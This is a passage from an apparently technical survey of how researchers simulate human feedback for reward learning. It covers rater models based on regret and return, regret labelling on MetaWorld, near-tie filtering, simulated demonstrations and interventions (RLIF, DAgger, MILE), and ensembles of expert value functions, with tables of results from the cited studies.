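Researchers can also try to change how people answer so that their answers fit the rule. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) did this in five experiments, most of them with the delivery van, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They taught all participants the rewards, then randomly assigned them to a control group or to a group they steered towards a particular rule. Afterwards they measured whether the target rule predicted the steered group's answers better than the control group's, and whether a learner that assumed the rule did better with the steered group's answers.

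To steer people's judgments, the researchers displayed each segment's partial return or regret on the screen, without telling people to use it. This works only if the experimenter knows the true reward, so they treated it as a proof of concept. They also taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and had them practise with feedback. Some participants then judged the van, and others judged a spaceship in a new game with different rewards.

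The least intrusive method changed only the question. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?", the reward group read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group read "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Another experiment changed the question in a game where tunnels moved the van to random places.

| Method | Target rule | People (steered / control) | Did answers move towards the rule? | Did the learned reward improve? |
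|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number on screen | Reward | 39 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Number on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training, same game | Reward | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No, it got worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training, new game | Reward | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training, new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
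| Question | Reward | 9 / 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Yes |
| Question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Question, random tunnels | Outcome-based regret | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Question, random tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

Training for the reward rule carried over to the new game, but training for the regret rule didn't. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, because calculating regret is harder and the people who had learned it reported more trouble concentrating. There was also less room for improvement with the regret rule, because the untrained control group already followed it more closely than the trained group followed the reward rule. This result agrees with the earlier delivery data and suggests that people judge roughly by regret without calculating anything.

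People who had learned the reward rule followed it more closely in the original game, but the reward learned from their answers was worse than the one learned from the control group's. The researchers attribute this to the rule not determining the reward, the same kind of weakness as in the gamble. Matching the algorithm's assumption therefore doesn't guarantee useful feedback.

In the tunnel game, regret based on decisions differs from regret based on outcomes, which the researchers call change in expected return. They tried to steer people towards the outcome-based kind by asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" This wording didn't move answers significantly in that direction, but it did move them significantly towards decision-based regret.

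The groups are small, and the researchers judged the last column by eye from performance curves. Even so, the results make it doubtful that any single rule can represent human raters in general. Feedback simulated with the reward rule is closer to the answers of people asked about immediate outcomes than to those of people asked which path they prefer.

### Producing regret labels

Experimenters can calculate optimal values exactly in a small grid world, but they have to estimate them for a robot arm. Hejna and colleagues estimated these values for six MetaWorld tasks. They first trained policies to roughly 50% success, although the actual rates ranged from 16% for pressing a button to 60% for opening a drawer. They then recorded 2,500 episodes per task, adding random noise to the actions, and cut out 64-step segments.

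They then trained an expert with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns a policy and a Q-function together and rewards the policy for staying somewhat random. Before training, they put all the recorded episodes into the replay buffer, the store of past experience from which the Q-function learns. As a result, the expert's estimates also covered the clumsy behaviour it would later judge. They trained the expert until it succeeded every time.

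Soft actor-critic provides Q-values but no separate V. To estimate V for a state, Hejna and colleagues sampled 64 actions from the expert's policy and averaged their Q-values. This average leaves out the bonus for randomness in the algorithm's definition of V, but that hardly affects comparisons if the expert is about equally random in every state.

They scored each whole segment by the negative of its optimality gap. This uses only two estimates, whereas estimating Q and V at each of the 64 steps and summing the differences uses 128 and accumulates their errors. If every estimate had an independent error of typical size 1 and γ were 1, the error would be about 1.4 for the whole-segment score and about 11 for the sum.

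Hejna and colleagues also tried calculating advantages from the probabilities the expert assigned to actions, and estimating values by letting the expert take over from states in the segment. In theory all these methods are equivalent, but in practice their labels disagreed. They chose whole-segment scoring because it usually had the highest average agreement with the other methods. The method with the highest agreement isn't necessarily the most accurate, since several methods relied on the same Q-function and could share its errors.

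Once each segment has a score, generating comparisons takes almost no extra work. Ranking 2,500 segments gives all of the roughly 3.1 million possible comparisons between them. Hejna and colleagues used such complete rankings as well as sparser data in which each segment appeared in only one comparison. In both cases the labels followed the rule on which their method is based. This favoured the method, and human raters' labels may not follow the same rule.

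Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, followed the same recipe but didn't add the recorded episodes to the expert's training data. They expected this might make their labels noisier, and gave the same labels to every method they compared. When they ran Contrastive Preference Learning with dense comparisons, its success rate at picking an object from a bin fell from 76% on the original data to 23% on theirs, but its success rate at pressing a button rose from 25% to 64%. These changes don't isolate the effect of label noise, because Hejna and colleagues had also cut the steps after a success from their recordings, while Cho and colleagues kept them.

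Cho and colleagues also define regret differently, by comparing the optimal value of a state with the return that the agent's own policy would collect after the chosen action. Suppose the agent in the maze takes a correct first step but its policy will later waste two steps. The first step has zero regret by the usual definition, because an expert could take over and lose nothing, but positive regret by Cho and colleagues' definition, because the agent's own policy will still waste the two steps. They use this definition in the learning algorithm, which receives information about the policy behind each segment, but their simulated rater still uses the expert's values.

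The calculation is simpler when a rater compares two single actions in the same state. The starting value is the same for both and cancels, so the action with the higher Q-value has less regret. Hejna and colleagues show that Direct Preference Optimization, a method for training language models on pairs of replies to the same prompt, is a special case of their method with one-step segments. If the conversation ends with the reply, its Q-value is its reward, so ranking by reward and ranking by regret give the same result. If the conversation continues, the rankings can differ, because a reply that earns a high reward now may lead to a worse exchange later.

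### Dropping near-ties

Whichever rule a program uses, it can pick a winner even when two scores differ only in the tenth decimal place. Metz and colleagues removed such cases by dropping pairs whose returns differed by less than 10% of the standard deviation of returns. If the standard deviation is 20, the threshold is 2, so the filter drops a pair with returns of 50 and 51 but keeps one with returns of 50 and 53. For normally distributed returns, it removes about 6% of random pairs.

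A Bradley–Terry rater would be most error-prone on the dropped pairs. If β is set so that the rater chooses correctly 90% of the time when the returns differ by one standard deviation, it is right only 55% of the time when they differ by a tenth of that. A dataset without these pairs is easier than one from people, who have to look at both clips before they can tell that the choice is close. The filter also means that every randomly flipped label falls on a pair with a clear winner, whereas a Bradley–Terry rater errs most on close pairs.

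Studies with people also filter comparisons. Knox and colleagues let participants answer "same" or "can't tell", and kept the "same" answers but discarded the "can't tell" answers. These answers depend on what people perceive, while the filter used by Metz and colleagues depends on hidden returns, so the two can remove different pairs. For example, if two clips look almost identical but have very different returns, Metz and colleagues' filter keeps the pair even though people find it hard to compare.

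The filter can also drop pairs that people find easy to judge. Knox and colleagues describe a task with a reward of −1 per step, in which one agent takes two steps towards the goal and another takes two steps away. Both have a return of −2, so the filter drops the pair. But the regrets are 0 and 4, and a rater using the regret rule with β = 1 would have a 98% chance of preferring the agent that approaches the goal. In a maze with a single reward at the goal, the filter drops every pair in which neither agent reaches the goal, so it discards all the information in those pairs about which agent was heading the right way.

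## Generating demonstrations, corrections and interventions

Unlike ratings and comparisons, simulated demonstrations and corrections need a policy that can already do the task.

### Replaying a segment with experts

A simulator can save the complete state of its world and restore it later. While recording segments from partly trained agents, Metz and colleagues also saved the state in which each segment began. Their Algorithm 2 then processes one segment at a time:

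1. Restore the simulator to the saved state.
2. Let one expert act for as many steps as a segment lasts, and record its states, actions and rewards.
3. Do the same from the same state with every other expert.
4. Compute the discounted return of each recording and keep the best one.
5. Store that recording if its return is higher than the original agent's. Otherwise store nothing.

With four experts, 10,000 segments and 50 steps each, this takes up to 2 million simulated steps per dataset.

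Suppose the agent crossed the rug in the room and earned 5. An expert that goes around the rug earns 8.1 from the same square, so the algorithm stores the expert's walk. If all the experts cross the rug, the best of them also earns 5, and the algorithm stores nothing because an expert must earn more than the agent.

The check in the last step counts only rewards inside the segment. In the maze with a single reward at the goal, an expert may take three steps towards the goal where the agent took three steps away from it. Both segments earn 0, so the algorithm discards a good correction. A check based on the optimality gap would keep it, since the expert's gap is 0 and the agent's is 2.241. The problem is smaller for running robots, which earn some reward at almost every step.

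Metz and colleagues found that the experts usually improved on the original segments, but that their returns varied widely. Some segments begin in a bad position, such as with a robot already toppling over, and an expert can at best recover. The expert's recording still enters the dataset as a demonstration, although a person asked to demonstrate running would be unlikely to start from a fall.

### One recording, two kinds of feedback

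Metz and colleagues use each stored expert recording as both a correction and a demonstration. They pair it with the agent's own segment for the correction and with a segment of random behaviour for the demonstration, and treat the expert's recording as the better one in both pairs. They chose random behaviour because it worked better in their experiments than other suboptimal behaviour.

The two pairs give the reward model different information. If the agent crossed the rug and the expert went round it, both walks start on the same square and end at the dock, so the correction isolates the rug as the reason for the preference. The random walk in the demonstration pair probably never reaches the dock. The reward model can fit that preference by giving the dock a high reward, without learning anything about the rug.

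Metz and colleagues formally define a demonstration as a trajectory with at least as much reward as any other. Their training pairs only require a demonstration to beat random behaviour, which a mediocre expert also does.

### When the simulator can't be reset

Some simulators and all real-world environments can't be restored to a saved state. For these, Metz and colleagues suggest querying an expert for the action it would take in a recorded state and using that action as a one-step correction.

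This needs only the recording, but the recording doesn't show what the expert's action would have led to. The algorithm therefore can't compare returns to discard bad advice. A one-step correction then amounts to penalising disagreement with the expert, the approach Metz and colleagues rejected for ratings. If the expert also has a Q-function, an experimenter could keep only corrections with a higher Q-value than the agent's action, but this check is only as accurate as the Q-function.

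### Ratings and demonstrations can describe different goals

Metz and colleagues had no optimal expert for any test environment, so feedback from their experts did not match feedback from the true reward. They consider this mismatch their method's biggest limitation. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, the best of the four experts scored 5,860 and the fourth 3,717, so at least three of them were far from optimal.

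Suppose all four experts in the room with the rug learned to cross it. Their crossing earns 5, which passes the check because an agent that wanders on bare floor earns 0. The resulting demonstrations and corrections all favour crossing the rug, and a reward model trained on them may learn that rug squares are good. A model trained on ratings of walks in the same room learns that rug squares are bad, because walking round the rug earns 8.1.

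This complicates comparisons between kinds of feedback. If agents learn better from ratings than from demonstrations, the reason may be the kind of feedback or the quality of the experts. Metz and colleagues found that their demonstration-based reward models correlated less with the true reward, and they attribute this to the dependence on experts. Rating by the optimality gap would reduce the mismatch, since the ratings would also depend on the experts, but it would add the value network's errors to the ratings.

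Baur and colleagues control demonstration quality directly. Their simulated demonstrator picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(β·Q(s, a)), where Q approximates the optimal Q-values. With β = 10, their setting for grid worlds, it picks the better of two actions 73% of the time if their Q-values differ by 0.1 and 99% of the time if they differ by 0.5. They also use far fewer demonstrations, with one per grid world and between 4 and 32 in the other tasks.

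### How simulated demonstrators differ from people

The most obvious difference between simulated and human correction is the ability to reset. A program can return a simulated hopping robot to the same mid-air position, speed and joint angles as often as needed, while a person correcting a real robot has to start from wherever the mistake left it.

An expert policy acts directly through the agent's controls, while people need a device such as a joystick, which limits how precisely they can move the robot. Fatigue also doesn't affect a policy's demonstrations, however many it produces. Experimenters can add errors by perturbing the recorded states and actions, but random perturbations don't reproduce the habits of a person using a joystick.

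A trained policy also tends to solve a task in one way, so four experts supply at most a few styles, which may differ from those of humans. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that reinforcement learning may find strategies a person wouldn't demonstrate, and that motion planners move more smoothly and directly than human operators.

These differences affect which learning methods appear to work well. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on synthetic and human demonstrations, varying more than 50 design choices. They concluded that synthetic demonstrations are a poor proxy for human ones, and that testing only on synthetic demonstrations may favour algorithms that perform poorly with human ones.

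*SynthDemo-RL* (2026) compares human demonstrations with synthetic ones produced under the guidance of a language model. The two sets had the same number of episodes and the same source of starting states, and the synthetic set contained only successes. Robot policies trained on the human set succeeded 97.7% of the time, compared with 56.7% for those trained on the synthetic set. In the group of tasks for which the paper reports a diversity test, the synthetic demonstrations were about as varied as the human ones, so a lack of variety doesn't explain the gap there. The movements in the two sets differed statistically.

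Synthetic demonstrations can work better when they start from human ones. *Physical AI* reports that a system called MimicGen generated more than 50,000 demonstrations by adapting about 200 human ones to new scenes. Policies trained on the generated demonstrations performed about as well as policies trained on additional human demonstrations. The adapted movements keep human habits that a policy trained from scratch on a reward lacks.

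### A simulated supervisor that steps in

People supervising a robot often take over only when something goes wrong. To simulate this, a program needs a rule for when to step in and a policy for what to do next.

In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) proposed learning from the timing of interventions. Their method gives the agent a reward of −1 for the step just before an intervention and 0 for every other step, so the agent learns to avoid being interrupted. They argue that mistakes are often easier to notice than to correct. For example, a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision has noticed a real problem, but the car should learn to avoid such situations rather than to brake hard.

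For their simulations, they used a supervisor with two separate parts. One policy acts after a takeover and may be poor. A reference value function, Q_ref, judges the agent and may be much better. The probability of an intervention in state s is

P(intervention) = p if Q_ref(s, a_sup) > Q_ref(s, a_agent) + δ, and 1 − p otherwise

Here a_sup is the action the supervisor's policy would take, a_agent is the agent's action, and δ is the shortfall the supervisor tolerates. Luo and colleagues set p, which they call β, to about 0.95. Even an agent that never makes a mistake therefore has a 5% chance of being interrupted at each step, and an 8% chance of getting through 50 steps without an interruption.

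The rule compares the agent's action with what the supervisor's own policy would do, not with the best possible action. If that policy would also step onto the rug, the agent faces only the 5% background risk of an interruption for doing so, no matter how low the move's Q_ref value is. The simulated supervisor is therefore less able to spot mistakes it lacks the skill to avoid than one would expect from the argument about safety drivers.

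In practice, Luo and colleagues replaced the fixed tolerance with a relative one. The supervisor probably steps in if 0.97 × Q_ref(s, a_sup) exceeds Q_ref(s, a_agent). The tolerance is then 3 when the supervisor's action is worth 100, and 0.3 when it is worth 10. This works only for positive values. If both actions are worth −100, the left side is −97, which exceeds −100, so the rule triggers even though the actions are equally good.

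### Comparison with DAgger

Luo and colleagues compared their method with DAgger, a family of methods in which the agent acts and then learns to copy the expert's actions in the states it has reached. In the classic version, the expert labels those states afterwards. In HG-DAgger, the expert takes over during the episode. The table gives success rates for turning a pen with a simulated hand, and percentages of a reference expert's score for a walking robot and a hopping robot. It leaves out supervisors of medium skill.

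| Task | Supervisor's own score | RLIF, value-based interventions | RLIF, random interventions | Best DAgger variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | about 90 | 88 | 43 | 79 |
| Pen | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking | about 110 | 109 | 107 | 113 |
| Walking | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 20 |
| Hopping | about 110 | 109 | 94 | 87 |
| Hopping | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

Copying a strong supervisor also works well, and one DAgger variant even did better than RLIF in the walking task. When the supervisor is weak, DAgger learns to copy its weak behaviour, while RLIF with value-based interventions performs far better than the supervisor.

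Much of this advantage comes from the reference value function. The supervisors for the DAgger variants intervened at random or when the agent's action differed too much from theirs, so DAgger never benefited from Q_ref. When Luo and colleagues trained Q_ref on data from a poor expert, RLIF's score in the walking task with the weakest supervisor dropped from 103 to 34. The simulation therefore combines a supervisor that can barely walk the robot with nearly exact estimates of how good each step is. People may judge actions better than they perform them, but their judgments aren't necessarily that accurate.

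The agents also started with recordings of expert behaviour, 10 episodes for walking and 50 for hopping. Simply copying those recordings scored 44 in walking and 65 in hopping, which may explain how RLIF reached 75 in hopping with random interventions from a weak supervisor.

Luo and colleagues then replaced the simulated supervisor with a person, who watched a real robot arm and could take over by touching a 3D mouse. In one task, the arm had to use camera images to push a peg into a matching hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. It succeeded in all 20 test trials after six rounds of training, which took about 20 minutes in total. In the other task, it had to hook a piece of cloth and pull it open, and succeeded 95% of the time after seven rounds.

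The experiment shows that the learning method can work with a person. They present this as confirmation that their model reflects real interventions, but they didn't check whether the operator stepped in when the rule predicted, and the method might also work with interventions that follow a different rule.

### When people step in

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, checked the timing of interventions by having eight people supervise a simulated robot arm in three tasks, which produced about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers trained a reference value function for each task and divided the value of the robot's action by that of the best action. The relative rule in RLIF compares essentially this ratio with 0.97. The ratio was almost the same whether or not people stepped in, so it couldn't have predicted their interventions.

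Recent progress was a better predictor. People tended to step in after the value of the robot's state had stopped rising or had fallen over several steps. Teegavarapu and colleagues turned this into a rule that makes an intervention likely when

V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋ₖ) < δ

where k is the number of steps over which the supervisor measures progress and δ is the least acceptable progress.

In the maze, the relative rule and the progress rule treat an agent that takes one wrong step and then two correct ones differently. The wrong step has a Q-value of 3.874, compared with 4.783 for the correct one, so the relative rule triggers an intervention with 95% probability. Under the progress rule with k = 3 and δ = 0, the value of the agent's state rises from 4.783 to 5.314 over the three steps, so an intervention is unlikely. If the agent takes three wrong steps, the value drops to 3.487 and the progress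 rule probably triggers an intervention.

People's corrections were also worse than the reference policy's actions and often followed a different plan from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the other side. The researchers therefore simulated corrections with a half-trained policy that succeeds 50 to 70% of the time. When four people trained robots with six learning methods, RLIF failed to learn within the allotted number of steps. This makes the success with the peg weaker evidence for the simulated supervisor. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tasks and training budgets differed.

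Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, modelled two other influences on the decision: what the supervisor expects the robot to do, and the effort of taking over. People usually have to decide before they see the robot's next action. If a is the action the person would take, the probability of an intervention is

Φ(Q(s, a) − Q̂(s) − c)

where Q̂(s) is the average Q-value of the actions the person expects from the robot, c is the cost of the effort, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the person's action is better by 2, they step in 84% of the time when c = 1 but only 16% of the time when c = 3. The model also explains why people are quicker to stop a robot heading for a glass jar than one heading for a plastic jar, since breaking the glass costs more.

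In a study with ten people and a real robot arm, this model predicted interventions better than a neural network trained on earlier interventions. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that it uses only the current state and does not account for the fact that people may wait to see whether the robot recovers, a behaviour Teegavarapu and colleagues found.

### Stops

The simplest intervention is an emergency stop, which shows that something was wrong but not what to do instead. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) models the stop as a probability for each state and action, and its experiments add a human reaction delay. Baur and colleagues built a kind of memory into the formula itself.

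In their model, the chance of a stop grows with the agent's accumulated mistakes. Let Δₜ be the difference between the Q-value of the best action at step t and that of the agent's action, both under the optimal policy. If the supervisor hasn't stopped the agent earlier, the probability of a stop at step τ, called the hazard, is

h(τ) = 1 − exp(−λ Σ ρ^(τ−t) Δₜ)

where the sum runs over all steps from the first to τ. The parameter λ controls how strict the supervisor is. If λ is 0, the supervisor never stops the agent. The parameter ρ, between 0 and 1, controls how long mistakes count. If ρ is 1, every mistake counts fully until the end, and if it is close to 0, only the latest action matters.

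At each step of the segment, the program randomly determines whether the supervisor stops the agent. The learner treats a segment without a stop as weak evidence of good behaviour, since the supervisor might have stopped the agent later.

The maze shows what ρ does. The table gives the hazard at each step with λ = 0.5.

| Agent's steps | ρ | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
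| Three away from the goal | 0.1 | 37% | 37% | 34% |
| Three away from the goal | 0.9 | 37% | 56% | 67% |
| One away, then two towards | 0.1 | 37% | 4% | Below 1% |
| One away, then two towards | 0.9 | 37% | 34% | 31% |

Baur and colleagues set ρ to 0.1 in their experiments. A mistake then has a tenth of its weight one step later and a hundredth after two steps, so mistakes hardly accumulate. In practice, their simulated supervisor reacts to the latest action, much as in RLIF, and not to a lack of progress. A higher ρ would make it less likely to intervene after small mistakes that don't continue, but would also keep the hazard high after the agent had recovered.

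To set λ, they took the highest sum of discounted mistakes reached in each segment, found the median of these values across all segments, and divided 1 by it. An agent whose discounted mistakes add up to the median then has a 63% chance of being stopped at that step. As with the calibration set for ratings, strictness depends on the segments in the dataset, so the same mistake is more likely to lead to a stop if the segments come from skilled agents than if they come from clumsy ones.

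### Oracles for the experiments, people for the final test

Many studies use simulated feedback throughout development and bring in people only at the end. Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) did this in *CueLearner* for relative feedback, corrections that give a direction, such as "more to the left", instead of a better action. They tested it on a simplified game of billiards and a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk to a goal without hitting anything.

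The researchers judged it impractical to have people label behaviour for so many experiments and repetitions, so they built an oracle for each task. For billiards, they trained an agent with double deep Q-learning, the same algorithm they were trying to speed up. For navigation, they used a probabilistic roadmap planner, which samples positions in the environment, links those with a clear path between them, and searches the resulting network for a route. Each oracle supplied both demonstrations and relative feedback. A planner needs no training on a reward, but it requires the locations of the obstacles, whereas the robot receives only laser measurements of its surroundings.

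In the final experiment, Schiavi and colleagues gave the navigation feedback themselves, labelling each action as already optimal or as needing to turn clockwise or anticlockwise. They collected 500 labels in less than 40 minutes, and the robot trained with them walked through real obstacle courses with few collisions. They report no success rates for this robot, so readers cannot compare the result with those from the planner's labels.

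They didn't test billiards with people, although it demands much finer judgement than navigation. When they adapted the trained billiards agent to changed conditions, they limited the corrections to 1 degree in one scenario and 0.3 degrees in the other two. The oracle can determine which side of the best angle such a shot lies on, but a person looking at the table probably can't. In navigation, heading for the goal worked nearly as well as learning from demonstrations, so people had a much easier question to answer.

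## What several experts add to one

Schiavi and colleagues used a single oracle for each task. Metz and colleagues trained five experts per task, each from a different random seed, the number that fixes a network's initial weights and the chance events of its training. They kept the four with the highest scores. For the six robots that run, hop or swim, they report each expert's average return over ten test episodes:

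| Robot | Best | Second | Third | Fourth | Dropped | Fourth as a share of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,550 | 5,254 | 5,124 | 5,095 | 4,908 | 92% |
| Walker2d | 5,860 | 5,072 | 4,018 | 3,717 | 3,098 | 63% |
| Swimmer | 359 | 355 | 321 | 317 | 295 | 88% |
| Ant | 4,306 | 4,132 | 4,122 | 3,990 | 3,602 | 93% |
| Hopper | 3,557 | 3,268 | 3,250 | 3,206 | 3,192 | 90% |
| Humanoid | 6,255 | 5,894 | 5,854 | 5,683 | 5,404 | 91% |

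The experts are most unequal on Walker2d. On Hopper, only 14 points separate the fourth expert from the dropped one, so chance in the ten test episodes may have determined which one was kept.

### What the experts are for

At the most basic level, the experts supply the behaviour to be judged, since all segments come from 20 checkpoints of their training. In the main experiments, ratings, comparisons and descriptions use nothing else from the experts. Demonstrations and corrections also use the best of the four experts' replays. Only the alternative ratings, which are based on the optimality gap, use the average of the four experts' value estimates.

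Metz and colleagues use two other kinds of ensemble that are easy to confuse with an ensemble of experts. Each of their reward models averages the predictions of four overlapping sub-networks, and in one experiment they also average reward models trained on different kinds of feedback. Unlike additional experts, which change the feedback itself, both of these ensembles are part of the learner and change only what it infers from the feedback.

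### Averaging value estimates

Each value function predicts the return of its own expert, so four accurate estimates can still differ. If two experts in the room with the rug go round it and two cross it, their values at the start are 8.1 and 5 respectively. The average, 6.55, is the value of picking one of the four experts at random, which is lower than the best expert's 8.1. On Walker2d, an agent as good as the best expert would therefore tend to have negative gaps.

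The estimates also contain errors, and averaging reduces these only as far as they are independent. Suppose each estimate has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ. The average of n estimates then has an error variance of

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

To see why, split each error into a part that all experts share, with variance ρσ², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The shared part is the same in every estimate, so averaging leaves it unchanged. The separate parts partly cancel, and their variance shrinks to 1/n of what it was. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, apply an equivalent formula to panels of language models that judge text. They also calculate how many independent judges a panel is worth, and how much its members should disagree, measured as the average squared distance from the panel's mean. For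 four experts, the formulas give:

| Correlation ρ | Error variance of the average | Worth how many independent experts | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25σ² | 4 | 0.75σ² |
| 0.5 | 0.625σ² | 1.6 | 0.375σ² |
| 1 | σ² | 1 | 0 |

Metz and colleagues suggest that more value functions might make the estimates more reliable. If the experts' errors had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, going from four experts to a hundred would lower the error variance of their average only from 0.625σ² to 0.505σ², where σ² is the error variance of a single expert.

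The correlation between the experts' errors was not measured, so how much averaging helped can only be inferred. The experts for a task share the ground-truth reward, the training algorithm and the network architecture, so they probably share some errors. For example, if all four experts learn to cross the rug, each values the starting square at 5 instead of the optimal 8.1, and the average is also 5. A missing input, such as the goal's position in MetaWorld, also affects all four value functions alike.

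A shared error that is the same in every state does not change the ranking of equally long segments that end before the episode does, because it adds the same amount to each segment's gap.

Metz and colleagues also saw several value functions as a way to detect unfamiliar states, where estimates may be wrong. Disagreement can reveal such states, but agreement doesn't prove that an estimate is right. In the table, expected disagreement falls as the error of the average rises, and the two always sum to σ². Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can identify the shared error from the judges' scores alone. An experimenter with a simulator can check an estimate by letting an expert continue from the state and comparing its actual return with the prediction. This exposes errors in the value network, but it doesn't reveal a better route that all the experts missed.

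Research on reward models for language models found the same limit. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested ensembles whose members differed only in their random seeds, and found that they reduced the exploitation of reward errors but could still be exploited where all members made similar mistakes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that ensembles of unbiased reward models approach the best achievable result as members are added, but warns that models fine-tuned from the same base may not meet this condition.

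### Picking the best of four

When a task involves chance, keeping the expert recording with the highest return selects for luck as well as skill. Metz and colleagues do not report testing for this effect, but it follows from the selection rule.

Suppose a driving agent is behind two slow cars. One expert waits and always earns 10. The other three squeeze between the cars, which earns 12 nine times out of ten and loses 50 in a crash the rest of the time. That averages 5.8, so waiting is better. But if the three outcomes are independent, at least one of the risky experts gets through 99.9% of the time, and its 12 beats the careful expert's 10. Almost every stored demonstration therefore shows the risky manoeuvre succeeding, and none shows a crash.

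Requiring an expert to beat the original agent doesn't prevent the program from storing corrections that reflect only luck. If the agent is exactly as good as the four experts and luck alone decides the returns, each of the five recordings is equally likely to be the best. The program would then store an unnecessary correction for 80% of the segments.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) studies a similar problem in agents that imitate recordings with a chosen return. In its gambling game, a safe action always earns 1, while one gamble sometimes earns 1 but loses 2.5 on average. An agent that imitates all recordings with a return of 1 takes that gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17, however much data it has. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) traces such failures to a mismatch between the criterion for success, here the return of a single run,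 and the objective used to evaluate the agent, here the average return.

One remedy would be to run each expert several times from the saved state and keep a recording from the expert with the highest average. With enough runs, the careful driver would win with an average of 10 against 5.8. Paster and colleagues also propose using averages. Their method groups similar recordings and has the agent aim for a group's average return. It earned the maximum of 1 in the gambling game, while selecting by individual returns earned −0.02.

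The problem is probably small in most of the tasks that Metz and colleagues used. Paster and colleagues describe this family of simulated running robots as deterministic or nearly so, which means that the same actions from the same state bring the same return, and the best recording therefore shows the best behaviour. Luck could matter in the three driving tasks, which include other cars, if those cars behave differently from one replay to the next.

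### Disagreement between experts and between people

Metz and colleagues found that some value functions gave slightly high estimates and others slightly low ones, so the rating bins overlapped. They argue that this noise is compatible with how human raters behave, since researchers have reported noisy labels from crowd workers.

The experts resemble human raters in one respect: one that overestimates starting values gives lower scores, much like a strict rater. However, Metz and colleagues average the four gaps before using them, which removes much of this variation from the final ratings. To simulate the variation among a crowd of raters, an experimenter would let each expert rate separately.

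People also disagree for reasons that a change of random seed can't reproduce:

- **Aims.** *PrefMoE* (2026) fitted a reward model with several specialised sub-networks to preferences from 100 crowd workers. On a hopping task, one sub-network appeared to specialise in a stable gait and another in forward progress.
- **Knowledge.** Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, give the example of a robot that handles objects. Untrained operators can tell whether it grasped an object, but judging the stability of the grip or long-term wear takes an expert.
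- **Attention.** Some raters answer more carefully than others. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) simulates differences in reliability by mixing reliable, noisy and adversarial raters.

The four experts have the same reward and inputs and are equally consistent throughout, so they tend to disagree in different cases than people do. Metz and colleagues found that value estimates varied more in complex environments, where values are harder to learn. People with different aims can disagree even about an ordinary pair of clips, such as a fast, lurching run and a slow, steady one. Better training may bring the experts' value functions closer together, but people who want different things will still disagree after watching the clips more carefully.

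### Simulating different aims

LEMUR, a method for learning from several teachers at once, shows how to simulate such differences. It requires a ground-truth reward with separate components, which in its version of HalfCheetah are forward speed and a penalty for effort. Teacher A weights them 0.6 and 0.4, and teacher B reverses the weights. Each teacher adds up the weighted components over each segment and prefers the segment with the higher total.

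| Segment | Speed | Effort | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and strenuous | 10 | −6 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Slow and easy | 5 | −1 | 2.6 | 1.4 |

Expert A prefers the fast segment and expert B the slow one, and neither is mistaken. Adikari and colleagues treat mistakes separately, in another experiment where they flip up to 15% of the labels. Metz and colleagues' experts, by contrast, disagree only because of differences in skill or errors in estimation.

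The teachers' weights also vary slightly from question to question. Teacher A's weight on speed has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.09. The learner receives the exact weights behind each answer, which people couldn't supply. In a variant without this information, the method still learned to serve both teachers, though less well.

LEMUR trains a separate reward model for each teacher, then trains six policies that each balance the teachers differently. Adikari and colleagues compared it with training one reward model on all the answers and with averaging the two learned rewards. They found that both alternatives made almost no progress, and attributed this to the conflict between the teachers.

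That explanation is incomplete. Averaging A's and B's weights gives 0.5 and 0.5, a sensible objective for a running robot, so conflict alone shouldn't stop an agent from learning to run. The scoring also favours LEMUR, because each teacher's score comes from whichever of the six policies suits that teacher best, while the agents trained on pooled or averaged feedback have only one policy each.

Even when Adikari and colleagues moved the weights as far apart as 0.9 and 0.1, LEMUR earned over 90% of the return of an agent trained on the teachers' true rewards. They then took the teachers' place, one judging by speed and the other by calm, low-effort movement, and each answered 200 questions. Training on each person's answers alone produced visibly different gaits, with long bounds for speed and a low crouch for calm. Because written instructions assigned the aims, the test gives little evidence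 of how much people's own aims differ.

### Behaviour the experts never showed

Several experts can also widen the range of behaviour in the dataset, because each makes its own mistakes while learning a good policy. But all the segments come from the experts' training histories, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that the learned rewards are well defined only for behaviour like that in the dataset. They therefore didn't expect agents to surpass the experts easily, and their results mostly match that expectation.

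An agent trained on a learned reward looks for whatever behavior scores highest, which may be something no expert did. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed that this can go badly wrong even when every label is correct. For each of three simulated robot tasks, they took an expert policy and replaced between none and all of its actions with random ones. This gave 324 recordings of varied quality, and they used the ground-truth reward to compare all 52,326 possible pairs.

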